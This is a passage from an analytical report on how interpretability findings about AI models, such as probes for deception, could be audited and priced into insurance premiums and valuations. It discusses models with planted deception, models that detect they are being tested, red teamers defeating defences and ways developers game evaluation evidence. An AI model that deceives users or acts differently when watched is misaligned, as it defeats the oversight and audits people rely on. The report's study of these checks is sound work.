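The deepest outside access made public since then is at Anthropic. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. The METR team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). However, Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

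METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

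On the same day, METR published a second document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An investor can learn a lot from a disagreement like this, but it is still a matter of expert judgment, and a second group with the same access might judge differently. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

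No outside auditor appears to have published a check of an interpretability finding against a pass mark set in advance. METR's two November documents were not audits of such findings.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January to adopt minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, so an auditor could start work before there is a standard to audit against. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about the science of these evaluations and about the evaluators' independence, which depends partly on who pays them.

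No law or widely used standard appears to require interpretability findings. Brundage and colleagues noted in January that existing rules contain few substantive safety standards and generally just require developers to have safety policies. Fortune (2026) reports that some people read the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice as implying a need for independent auditors. The Act requires a "conformity assessment" for high-risk uses such as deciding who gets a loan, but providers can often do this assessment themselves. AEF-1, a new standard for AI evaluators, covers matters such as access, independence and disclosure, and lets evaluators choose their methods.

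Even without a new law, a developer could invite an audit of its interpretability work by publishing a claim precise enough to check, because auditors examine a company's own safety claims as well as its compliance with outside rules.

### The case for verifying performance instead

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) doubt that permission to use an AI system should depend on understanding its internals. They accept that internal evidence can reveal failures that ordinary tests miss, but consider it a fallacy to make such evidence the deciding condition. They would instead require an organisation to show that it can check, monitor and withdraw a system used for a particular purpose.

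Konrad and colleagues want each approval of a model to cover a specific use. Their first argument is that AI ability is uneven. In one experiment, management consultants who used AI did better on many tasks, but on one complex task they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than consultants without it. A general approval of the model would have covered that task along with the ones it helped with.

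Konrad and colleagues also compare AI with human experts, and they think demanding a full explanation from AI would impose a different kind of standard, not just a stricter one. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without a theory of how the surgeon's brain makes decisions. It relies on exams, supervised practice and records of results, and the authorities can withdraw the surgeon's licence.

Understanding a model's internals also may not be enough to control its behavior. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study that found a 53-point gap between how well researchers could detect hazards in a model's internal representations and how well the model's answers reflected them. The methods the researchers tried could not reliably make the model use this information in its answers.

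Konrad and colleagues propose replacing the demand for explanation with a measure called Verification Coverage. A bank might apply the measure's six components to its refund agent as follows.

| Component | What the bank might show |
|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Nearly all requests concern refunds, and the agent passes other questions to staff |
| Verifier strength | Staff can compare each decision with the order record |
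| Monitoring maturity | Staff review a random sample every week, large enough to detect a rise in errors |
| Accountability clarity | A named manager is responsible for the agent |
| Contestability | Customers can get reasons for a refusal and ask a person to review it |
| Revocation readiness | The bank has decided in advance what error rate will make it switch the agent off |

Each component scores 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 otherwise. The weakest one decides the result:

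$$
VC_{\min}(d) = \min_i v_i(d)
$$

where *d* is the particular use and *v* is the score for component *i*. If the bank had everything except a way for customers to appeal, its average would be a respectable 0.83, but its minimum would be zero and it could not use the agent. A score of 1 only makes the agent eligible for approval. Konrad and colleagues chose this rule because excellence in one area does not make up for a missing safeguard in another. Medicine shows the need for it, they argue, because regulators review AI devices before sale but only 62 of 692 approved devices in one review had a study planned to monitor them afterwards.

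This approach is very persuasive for the refund agent, whose mistakes are soon discovered. An underwriter could verify most of the six components with existing documents and logs.

The approach works less well for behaviour that appears only outside tests. An agent could earn all six points and still have a defect that affects its decisions only under some rare condition. Monitoring would reveal the defect once it started causing losses, which might be soon enough for the bank but not for an insurer exposed to accumulation risk. The comparison with surgeons fails here because many copies of an agent can share the same defect.

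Konrad and colleagues concede that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive aim, and that it is necessary where no other signal is reliable. They also recognise the problem of evaluation awareness and recommend using several kinds of evaluator. This helps if the evaluators have different weaknesses, but not if they all rely on the model's behaviour.

The clinical study is also a weaker objection for insurers than for engineers, who want to correct the model. An insurer that could reliably detect a hazard could refuse or limit cover without knowing how to fix it. Reliable detection is difficult, however. Until an interpretability method has a known error rate for such hazards, Konrad and colleagues are right that it should not decide whether a company may use a system. The method could still supplement their six checks when many policyholders share a model.

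### Rewriting "we found no deception feature"

An auditor could not check this statement because it does not identify the model, define deception or specify where the researchers looked. If the auditor found a feature labelled "withholding information from customers", the developer could reply that it had meant something else by deception.

A checkable version might read as follows, with invented figures:

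> We tested whether the refund agent deceives customers, by which we mean telling them they are not owed a refund when it has read records showing they are. On 10 November 2026 we ran the attached probe on the model with the attached checksum, using the agent's current instructions and tools. We used 10,000 test conversations and 10,000 real ones, chosen at random. On 20 October we had told the auditor that the model would pass if the probe flagged no more than 1 per cent of either set. It flagged 0.4 per cent of the test conversations and 0.5 per cent of the real ones. Under the same rule, 21 of 30 models with planted deception failed, as did 2 of 40 sound models. We ran no other analyses for this claim. The result expires on 10 February 2027, or earlier if the weights, instructions or tools change.

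The auditor would first compute the model's checksum and confirm that customers were using the same version. The auditor would then rerun the probe on the original conversations, which should give almost exactly the original figures, and run it on a new sample of 10,000 real conversations. If nothing important had changed, chance should rarely move the new result more than about 0.2 percentage points from the original 0.5 per cent, so the model should still pass comfortably. The auditor would also rerun the probe on some of the planted and sound models to check the error rates.

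These error rates are the same as in the earlier example, so the clean result has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. But with only 30 planted models, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52 to 83 per cent, which would put the ratio between about 2 and 6 even if the false alarm rate were exactly right. The ratio also applies only to deception similar to the kind the researchers planted.

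The rewritten claim sounds much less impressive than the original, but it can fail a test. If the probe flagged 3 per cent of the auditor's new conversations, the model would not pass, even if the developer had a plausible explanation for every flag. The developer could use those explanations to design a better probe, but would have to set a new pass mark and test the new probe on a fresh set of conversations.

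## How a finding could change a premium or a valuation

Suppose that the auditor confirms the claim about the refund agent and the model passes. The insurer still has to decide how much less to charge, if anything. Trout and colleagues offer a schematic formula for the premium:

$$
\text{premium} = \frac{\text{severity} \times \text{probability} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{system} \times \text{sector} \times \text{accumulation}}{1 - \text{profit margin}}
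$$

Severity is the average cost of an incident, probability is the chance of an incident each time someone uses the agent, and exposure is how much the customer uses it. Together they give the expected loss. The other three terms adjust this figure for the system's design, the customer's industry and accumulation risk.

For example, the refund agent might handle a million requests a year, of which one in 5,000 leads to an insured loss averaging $500. The expected loss is then $100,000. If the insurer multiplies this by 0.9 for good safeguards, 1.2 for the financial sector and 1.1 for accumulation risk, and wants a 10 per cent margin, the premium is

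$$
\frac{100{,}000 \times 0.9 \times 1.2 \times 1.1}{1 - 0.1} = \$132{,}000
$$

A real insurer would also add its expenses.

### Where internal evidence fits in the formula

An interpretability finding could change an insurer's estimate of the probability of a loss. The insurer would base that estimate on performance evaluations, but these miss defects that appear only outside tests, so it has to raise the estimate to allow for them. If an examination of the model's internals found no sign of such defects, the insurer could justify a smaller increase.

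The finding could instead change the system term. Insurers use this kind of adjustment for features they believe affect risk, even when they can't say exactly by how much. A company that ran a probe on its agent's activations during live use and sent flagged payments to staff might get a discount. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40 per cent based on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25 per cent for excellent security.

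The finding could also change the accumulation term, if it concerned a foundation model that many policyholders use.

An insurer should not count the same evidence twice. If it has already lowered the probability because a probe found nothing, it should not also give the full safeguard discount for that probe.

### What actuaries require of a rating factor

US actuaries who design such discounts follow Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12. Under the version in force, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* (2005), an actuary should choose characteristics that are related to expected outcomes, such as the cost of claims. The actuary can do this by showing that differences in "actual or reasonably anticipated experience" correlate with the characteristic, without establishing that it causes the outcome.

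The words "reasonably anticipated" matter for AI because they allow an actuary to act before claims arrive. The standard also permits expert opinion, and sometimes requires no demonstration at all. It gives the example that people with seriously impaired, uncorrected vision are riskier drivers, which nobody needs a study to conclude. An actuary could perhaps also conclude without a study that an agent is riskier if it can send unlimited payments without approval. It would be much harder to conclude this about a model because a sparse autoencoder feature labelled "deception" is unusually active.

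Under the standard, the characteristic should also be objective, meaning that it rests on facts that others can readily verify and nobody can easily manipulate. "Vision corrected to no better than 20/100" meets this test, while "blindness" does not. "The model is not deceptive" is like "blindness" in this respect. "The attached probe flagged no more than 1 per cent of 10,000 conversations" is closer to the 20/100 description, although a developer may be able to manipulate the result.

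Actuaries should also consider the cost of measuring a characteristic and whether a different one would give equivalent results. If a cheap behavioural test sorted models into the same groups as a probe, an actuary would have little reason to pay for the white-box access that the probe requires.

A proposed revision, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* (2024), would ask for slightly more. It says that the actuary should have a "rational explanation" that the relationship is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary", but still does not require proof of cause. Interpretability might help here, since researchers who had intervened on a model could explain why a high score should lead to more wrong payments. But the revision is not in force. The Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes it as in development, and the Board's list of *Ongoing Exposure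 Drafts* still included it in 2026.

Under the standard, an actuary could therefore use an interpretability finding today if they had a reasonable argument that it predicts losses. Deciding how large the discount should be is harder.

### A worked premium

Suppose that an insurer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the refund agent's model has a hidden defect. With the defect, the expected loss is $2 million a year. Without it, the expected loss is the $100,000 calculated above. Overall, the insurer expects to lose

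$$
0.05 \times 2{,}000{,}000 + 0.95 \times 100{,}000 = \$195{,}000
$$

More than half of this comes from a defect that is probably not there.

Now an auditor runs a test with a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, and the model passes. A defective model would pass 20 per cent of the time and a sound one 90 per cent of the time, so the probability of a defect falls to

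$$
\frac{0.05 \times 0.2}{0.05 \times 0.2 + 0.95 \times 0.9} \approx 0.012
$$

The expected loss falls to about $122,000. If the insurer passed on the whole reduction, the customer would save 37 per cent, which is close to the largest differences in nuclear insurance.

The answer is very different if the test is worse than the auditor believes.

| Detection rate | Chance of a defect after a clean result | Expected loss after a clean result | Justified discount | Expected loss if the test flags the model |
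|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | $122,000 | 37% | $663,000 |
| 50% | 2.8% | $154,000 | 21% | $496,000 |
| 20% | 4.5% | $185,000 | 5% | $281,000 |

An insurer that gave the 37 per cent discount when the true detection rate was 20 per cent would undercharge by about $63,000 a year on each such policy. The discount therefore depends mainly on the detection rate, which researchers have measured only on planted defects.

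The insurer can use the test even if it is unsure of the detection rate. If it thinks rates of 20 and 80 per cent are equally likely, it can use the average, 50 per cent, and offer a 21 per cent discount. In practice it would probably offer less, because losing money by overestimating the test is worse than losing some customers by underestimating it.

In the table, a flag at a detection rate of 80 per cent more than triples the expected loss, even though about 70 per cent of flagged models are sound. A customer with a sound model could therefore face a much higher premium or lose its cover because of a false alarm. The insurer could offer a second test with different weaknesses before deciding.

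The saving also has to cover the cost of the test. In this example, a customer could save at most $73,000 a year in expected losses, while the cheapest audits that Brundage and colleagues describe cost $300,000 to $600,000. The audit makes sense only if several customers share it, or if the developer pays because the result helps sell the model.

### How much loss data a link would need

Insurers could avoid relying on planted defects by waiting for claims and comparing models that passed the test with models that failed. The number of policies they would need in each group is approximately

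$$
n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}
$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the yearly claim rates in the two groups. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual standards, a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference that does not exist and an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that does.

Suppose customers whose models failed the test make claims at a rate of 1 per cent a year, and customers whose models passed do so at 0.5 per cent. To detect this difference, the insurer would need about 4,700 policies in each group for a year. Those 9,400 policies would produce only about 70 claims, which would provide almost all the information. The number of policies needed changes quickly with the claim rate.

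| Yearly claim rates to tell apart | Policies needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 2.5% | About 900 |
| 1% and 0.5% | About 4,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | About 47,000 |

So insurers could learn fairly soon whether a finding predicts common, moderate losses such as wrong refunds, but they would take longest to learn whether it predicts the rare, severe losses for which internal evidence would be most useful. An insurer with 1,000 policies could in principle collect data for nine years instead, but by then its customers would have replaced their models many times. These figures cover only how often customers claim. If a few claims cost far more than the rest, the insurer would need more data to compare total losses.

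### How driving data and security ratings became rating factors

Car insurers faced a similar problem with driving data, which a device or phone collects from the vehicle. They had adopted credit histories within about five years of the first insurers using them, but driving data spread more slowly. Weiss and Smollik wrote in 2012 that insurers with three-fifths of the US car market had started driving-data programmes, more than a decade after Progressive launched the first pilot.

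By then Progressive had 15 years of data. Canadian Underwriter's *Key driving behaviours better indicators of risk than traditional rating variables* (2012) reports the company's analysis of 5 billion miles of driving. Claims for drivers with the riskiest behaviour cost about two and a half times as much as claims for those with the safest. Progressive also found that driving behaviour had more than twice the predictive power of any other rating factor. The company was promoting its own programme, but it would also have lost money by basing prices on a factor that did not predict claims.

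*Data Mining of Telematics Data* (2023), a study by outside researchers, examined records from a large European insurer and found that driving behaviour varied widely both among people who had made claims and among those who had not. An individual driver's record is therefore much less informative about that driver than Progressive's averages might suggest.

Many programmes are voluntary, which makes their results harder to interpret. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2019) combined a large US insurer's claims with data on which customers had agreed to let it briefly monitor their driving. They modelled the decision to take part as well as the claims, because careful drivers have more reason to agree. Developers that invite auditors to inspect their models may also be more careful than others. If their customers made fewer claims, the insurer would have to work out how much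 of the difference came from the test result and how much from the kind of developer that volunteers.

Security ratings are a closer comparison. Bitsight sells scores for companies' cyber security, and gave the broker Marsh McLennan its ratings for 365,000 organisations. Marsh McLennan compared them with attacks between 2018 and 2021 that led its customers to notify an insurer or make a claim. *BitSight & MMC study correlates cyber ratings and security incidents* (Willard, 2022) reports that the overall rating and 13 narrower scores correlated with incidents. Bitsight stood to benefit from this result, though Marsh McLennan chose the method.

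Marsh McLennan (2023) also matched customers' answers about their security with their claims, and found that organisations that automatically applied secure settings to their servers and other systems were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. A later update, Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control in reducing cyber* (2025), reported that companies that regularly rehearsed their response to an attack were 13 per cent less likely to have an incident. Both precautions sound sensible, so an underwriter without claims data could easily have given them the same discount.

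Companies that apply secure settings automatically probably do many other things well, so the sixfold difference may overstate the settings' effect. An insurer can still use the difference to set a price, as long as it does not also give a full discount for each of those other things.

Interpretability findings could come to affect premiums in the same way if insurers recorded test results now and compared them with claims later. Recording a result would take little work if the developer had already published it. But drivers brake differently and companies secure their servers differently, whereas thousands of an insurer's customers may use the same model.

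### Customers who share a model

A finding about a model that many customers use could lower all their premiums. An insurer could use it to charge customers different premiums only if they used different models or versions, or had trained the model further themselves.

Shared models also reduce the amount that insurers can learn from claims. Suppose that the 9,400 policies in the earlier example covered agents built on ten models, with 940 policies for each. Customers who share a model will have slightly similar results. If the correlation between any two of them is only 0.01, the number of independent policies that would provide the same information is

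$$
\frac{9{,}400}{1 + (940 - 1) \times 0.01} \approx 900
$$

Selling more policies on the same ten models would hardly help, because the number could never exceed 1,000. The insurer mostly needs more models to learn whether a finding about them predicts losses.

Records of what each agent does would separate customers much better. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to set prices from them. The method starts with a trace, the log of an agent's messages and tool use during one task. Fixed rules score each action for how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly the agent is responsible for it. The difficulty of undoing an action multiplies the rest of the score, so an action that only reads data scores zero. Xu and colleagues then combine the scores with the value of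 the customer's assets and the policy's terms to estimate the loss the customer could claim.

For the refund agent, looking up an order would add nothing to the expected loss, but sending a payment would add a lot. Two banks with the same model could pay very different premiums if one let the agent pay customers and the other only let it draft recommendations.

In a simulated set of customers, charging one price for each product produced an average pricing error of $17,700, which this method reduced to $569. The single price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged some financial firms by up to $55,000. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because the paper's own rules also generated the losses that the prices had to match. Expert reviewers accepted 295 of 300 of the resulting labels unchanged, which supports the rules but cannot replace data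 from real claims. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that insurers do not yet have AI-agent claim histories that researchers could use.

The evidence from real logs is weaker. On 5,000 records of AI agents programming, the risk score reached 0.637 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A more complex model of the same logs reached 0.676, but Xu and colleagues preferred their score because an insurer could explain it to customers and claims staff. They also used the scores to decide when to send an action for review or run it in a restricted environment. On 1,000 real programming logs, this reduced the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases by 72 per cent, but the dollar losses were again estimates.

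Traces have a clear advantage over interpretability for everyday pricing because the customer already has the logs and doesn't need the developer's permission to share them. Pricing from traces works only for agents with a defined job and limited permissions, but a sensible bank would restrict a refund agent this way anyway. However, a hidden defect doesn't show up in the logs until something triggers it, and then it may appear in every customer's logs in the same week.

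### What a shared defect does to an insurer

Insurers normally reduce risk by selling many policies. If losses are independent, good and bad results largely cancel out and the average loss per policy becomes predictable. Xu and colleagues give a formula for what happens when one cause can affect everyone. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss approaches

$$
q(1-q)\,(\mu_{\text{defect}} - \mu_{\text{sound}})^2
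$$

where *q* is the chance of the shared failure, and each *μ* is the average loss per policy with or without it. The number of policies does not appear in the formula, so selling more of them cannot remove this risk.

If 1,000 customers use the model in the worked example, the insurer's expected loss is $195 million a year. The actual loss will be about $100 million if the model is sound and about $2 billion if it is defective. The standard deviation is $414,000 per policy. A clean result reduces it to about $203,000 if the test has an 80 per cent detection rate, but only to $393,000 if the rate is 20 per cent.

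Even the better test might not reduce the capital the insurer has to hold. European rules generally require enough capital to survive a year so bad that it should occur only once in 200 years, a probability of 0.5 per cent. The clean result leaves a 1.2 per cent chance of a defect, so the insurer still has to be able to pay $2 billion. The detection rate would have to exceed about 91 per cent to bring that chance below 0.5 per cent. An interpretability finding could therefore justify a much lower expected loss without letting the insurer hold less capital.

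Spreading customers across models can reduce the insurer's extreme losses more than testing can. If the insurer had 500 customers on each of two models, and the models' defects were independent, the chance that both were defective would be 0.25 per cent. The once-in-200-years loss would fall to about $1.05 billion without any test. But developers use similar training methods and data, so two models may well share a defect. Researchers with access to both could look for the same problem in each, and an insurer might find that comparison more useful than a clean result for either model alone.

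Trout and colleagues think that accumulation risk from AI is currently low, or that insurers can manage it with exclusions, but they expect this to change quickly. The insurer Allianz Commercial warns that losses in systemic AI scenarios can easily reach hundreds of millions, in an analysis summarised in Actuarial Post's *AI losses understate risk and are the tip of the iceberg*. If a policy excludes losses that originate in the foundation model, a finding about that model should hardly change the policy's price. The finding could still help the insurer decide whether to remove the exclusion, or how many policies to sell to users of that model.

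### Whether insurers can price this risk at all

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance law and cyber security policy, doubt that insurers will charge less for safer AI (*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, 2025). Most cyber insurers set prices by a company's revenue and industry because they could not reliably assess its security. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same for AI, where data on past losses is scarce and quickly out of date. Such pricing may keep insurers solvent, but customers could not lower their premiums by spending on safety.

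Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) predict in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that brokers and customers will press insurers to keep their assessments quick and unintrusive. An insurer that insisted on white-box access would probably lose business to a competitor that only sent a questionnaire. They also describe how lawyers supplied by cyber insurers sometimes avoid recording which safeguards a company had, because the record could help someone sue the company. Insurers would need those records to use a safeguard as a rating factor.

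Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers can assess at least some AI risks. They expect reasonably good models for autonomous vehicle crashes, which are visible and may be frequent enough to provide data.

Cristian Trout replied to them in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), with research he completed before joining AIUC and without its funding. He accepts that pricing individual companies' technology will be very hard, but argues that insurers have other tools. They can refuse to cover a company until it adopts a precaution, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. Crude prices also have some effect, since a developer that deploys its models more widely will pay more even if the insurer cannot tell how safe the models are.

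In a shorter article, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) adds that insurers can estimate risk well without a record of past losses. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers put the frequency of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time had put it at one in 20,000. Trout also points out that a live AI system is far cheaper to stress-test than a nuclear plant.

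The nuclear example shows that insurers can price a rare risk with little data, but engineers understood the parts of a reactor much better than anyone understands the parts of a language model. Cheap stress tests do not make up for this lack of understanding if the model detects that it is being tested.

There is also some evidence that skilled underwriting helps. Trout and colleagues report that the best quarter of cyber insurers paid out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market average. They think this is partly because those insurers select and monitor customers better. But they chose that quarter for its low losses, so it would look better than average even if those insurers had only been lucky. Stronger evidence would be that insurers with stricter checks had lower losses in later years.

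For interpretability, Schwarcz and Wolff are probably right about ordinary policies in the next few years, because a discount for a clean probe result would require expertise that most insurers lack and access that most customers can't grant. Trout's alternative of making a precaution a condition of cover avoids calculating a discount, but an insurer should still want evidence that the precaution works before refusing customers who lack it.

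Trout's case is stronger for catastrophic cover for the developers themselves. From conversations with insurers, he estimates that a few might offer up to several hundred million dollars of cover at an annual premium of about 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 per cent for typical cyber insurance. On a $300 million policy, evidence that persuaded an insurer to charge 4 per cent instead of 8 would save the developer $12 million a year, which could pay for a thorough inspection. The insurer would also have only a few models to examine.

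### The same finding in a valuation

An investor can apply the same reasoning to the chance that a developer fails, much as biotech investors adjust a drug's chance of approval. Suppose a developer would be worth $100 billion unless a hidden defect in its main model ruined it. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the model has a hidden defect, and half of such defects would make the shares worthless, the chance of ruin is 2.5 per cent and the developer is worth $97.5 billion.

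After a clean result from the test with an 80 per cent detection rate, the chance of ruin falls to about 0.6 per cent and the value rises by 2 per cent to $99.4 billion. At a detection rate of 20 per cent, the value rises by only 0.3 per cent. The same results justified larger changes in the insurance example, discounts of 37 and 5 per cent, because most of the insurer's expected loss came from the defect, whereas most of a developer's value depends on future sales. A small change in the investor's growth forecast would easily outweigh the gain from a clean result.

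A bad result would matter much more. If the better test flagged the model, the chance of ruin would rise to about 15 per cent and the developer's value would fall to $85.2 billion. A fund about to pay $975 million for a 1 per cent stake would be overpaying by about $123 million.

The test would flag the model 13.5 per cent of the time. If the fund could withdraw from the deal after a flag, the test would be worth about $17 million to it on average, or about $2.4 million if the detection rate were only 20 per cent. Even the weaker test might be worth buying at that price if the developer let the fund's experts run it before the deal closed.

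## How the evidence could be gamed, and what discourages it

The fund would gain its $17 million only if the developer let it see the test's result, whatever it was. More often, a developer examines its own model and chooses what to publish. It can make the evidence look much better than it is without telling the kind of plain lie that the SEC punishes in AI-washing cases.

### Five analyses and one clean result

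Selective reporting can make a clean result nearly worthless as evidence, and an insurer that relied on it would charge too little. Suppose that, as in the premium example, a test catches a defective model 80 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound ones. The developer runs five independent analyses of this quality and shows the insurer only a clean one. A defective model is now caught only if all five analyses flag it, so the effective detection rate is

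$$
0.8^5 \approx 0.33
$$

The insurer knows about only one analysis, so it would think the clean result had cut the chance of a defect from 5 per cent to 1.2 per cent. The true figure is 3.4 per cent, which justifies a discount of 15 per cent instead of 37, and the insurer would undercharge by about $43,000 a year.

Pre-registration prevents this if the developer lists every analysis and later reports all the results. If the list contains one analysis, the detection rate is 80 per cent again. The insurer can learn more from five analyses than from one if it also decides beforehand how many flags count as a failure.

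| What the developer does | Defective models that fail | Sound models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Registers and runs one analysis | 80% | 10% |
| Runs five and shows only a clean one | 33% | Almost none |
| Registers five; one flag is a failure | Over 99.9% | 41% |
| Registers five; two flags are a failure | 99% | 8% |
| Registers five; three flags are a failure | 94% | 0.9% |

Failing a model over a single flag would punish developers for testing more. Requiring three flags out of five would produce fewer false alarms and fewer missed problems than a single test, if the analyses make independent errors. But analyses of the same model often share blind spots. If all five always agreed, seeing them all would tell the insurer no more than seeing one, so the developer would gain nothing by choosing which to report.

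A developer can also get around pre-registration by running the analyses privately first, then registering one that it knows the model will pass. Repeating that analysis on new conversations would probably produce another pass, since the analysis may be unable to detect the model's defect. The auditor can solve much of this problem by picking the analysis at random after the developer has handed over the model. If four of the five analyses would flag the model, it then has an 80 per cent chance of failing.

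### Easier tests and friendlier auditors

A developer that runs only one analysis can still choose a weak tool, but it gains little by doing so if it has no idea whether its model is defective. With the 5 per cent chance of a defect in the premium example, the model would pass a test with an 80 per cent detection rate about 87 per cent of the time, and one with a 20 per cent rate about 90 per cent of the time. If the model is defective, however, the weaker tool raises its chance of passing from 20 to 80 per cent. Choosing a weak tool is therefore a mild warning sign, although the developer may only have wanted to save money.

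The developer can also limit what the evaluator tests. Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, runs the tests and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. A report that a refund agent does not lie about its refund policy could be accurate even if the agent leaks customers' addresses.

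AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, leaves room for gaming. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and has some discretion over which tools and data the audit covers. Zeltser advises buyers to check that the report names the agent, the model version, the tools and the data. If the report only refers to "the agent", the certificate probably does not cover what the buyer will use.

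Even a report that names the model version is little help if the company later ships a different one. HITRUST, which sets security standards, requires companies to document, test and approve any change of AI model before they deploy it. If the model comes from another developer, they must also review its release notes. This would catch a careless upgrade, but the company approves the change under its own policy, and the release notes may leave out changes that would affect an interpretability finding. An insurer would do better to compare the checksum of the model in use with the one in the audit record, if the developer will supply it.

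The company usually chooses its auditor. Zeltser warns that auditors compete for repeat business, and that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. Desai notes that the White House accord on external auditors does not define independence or auditor qualifications. Two developers could therefore both honor the accord with audits of very different quality.

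Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, suggests that professional bodies for AI assessors should keep public registers, have members review each other's work and publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases. It also wants assessors to carry professional indemnity insurance once the market offers it. Published outcomes would be particularly useful to underwriters, who otherwise have no easy way to tell a strict assessor from a lenient one. With enough claims data, an insurer could also compare the losses of customers that different assessors had approved.

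### Reasons not to look

A company that finds a serious defect may have to tell investors about it, and an injured customer's lawyers could use the record to argue that the company knew about the defect. A company can avoid both problems by never looking. Schwarcz and Wolff describe one example of this incentive, in which lawyers prefer not to record a company's safeguards. Trout describes another, in which lawyers supplied by cyber insurers sometimes stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company. The company may then face less liability, but it has a harder time learning what to fix.

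Fair prices also do surprisingly little to encourage testing. In the premium example, a clean result lowers the expected loss by $73,000 and a flag raises it by $468,000. The test flags the model 13.5 per cent of the time, so the average saving and the average increase are equal:

$$
0.865 \times 73{,}000 \approx 0.135 \times 468{,}000 \approx \$63{,}000
$$

This would happen with any figures, because the price before the test already reflects the average of the possible results. A customer that discloses every result should therefore expect to save nothing and still has to pay for the test, while one that can hide a flag should expect to save $63,000.

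A customer still benefits from testing if it can fix the problems the test finds. The insurer can also charge more to customers who report no test, on the grounds that some of them took one and failed. But a small company that could not afford the test would then pay the same surcharge as one hiding a bad result, so the insurer would need a test that most customers could afford.

Trout thinks the remedy has to come from governments. Laws that require companies to report data breaches have made incidents harder to hide, and Trout thinks insurers and their customers responded by focusing more on preventing harm. Trout also suggests no-fault liability for AI catastrophes, under which the developer would pay whether or not it had been negligent. A record of a known defect would then do less legal damage, because victims would not need it to win. But the record could still embarrass the company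 or alarm investors, so the incentive not to look for defects would weaken but not disappear.

### When a good score earns money

Rune Kvist of AIUC told Fortune in 2025 that insurance matters because it "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". It also creates an incentive to improve the score the insurer uses to measure that risk. A measure stops being a good guide once people have a reason to aim at it, an effect economists call Goodhart's law.

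Suppose 1,000 developers each submit a model to the test from the premium example before anyone offers a discount for passing. Fifty of the models are defective, and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 sound models. The other 865 models pass, including ten defective ones, so a model that passes has a 1.2 per cent chance of being defective.

Now suppose insurers offer a large discount for passing, and every developer whose model failed keeps working on it until it passes. Half of the 40 defective models that failed are fixed, and the other half improve only on what the test measures. All 1,000 models now pass, and 30 are defective. The models are safer overall, with 20 fewer defective than before, but a pass no longer distinguishes one from another, and a passing model now has a 3 per cent chance of being defective. An insurer that still used the old figure would undercharge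 by about $35,000 a policy.

No one in this example has to cheat, because a developer with a limited budget may simply fix whatever failed the test and leave the rest until later. The insurer therefore has to keep measuring the detection rate after the discount begins, using defective models that developers have not seen.

Changing the test also discourages gaming. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a November 2025 interview with AIUC's founders on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz raised the problem of defences that work only against a fixed list of attacks. He cited a paper in which human red teamers got past every defence they tried. AIUC adds new incidents and research to its tests every quarter. Asked how AIUC knows when to stop testing, Kvist said there was no single neat answer and it depended partly on how much assurance people were willing to pay for.

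A developer can also make an explanation itself misleading. Huang and Hooker warn of this in a Wharton article about their 2025 study, with Xin, of insurance pricing models. Insurers should assume that a developer can make readings of a model's internal activity misleading too.

### Who pays the certifier

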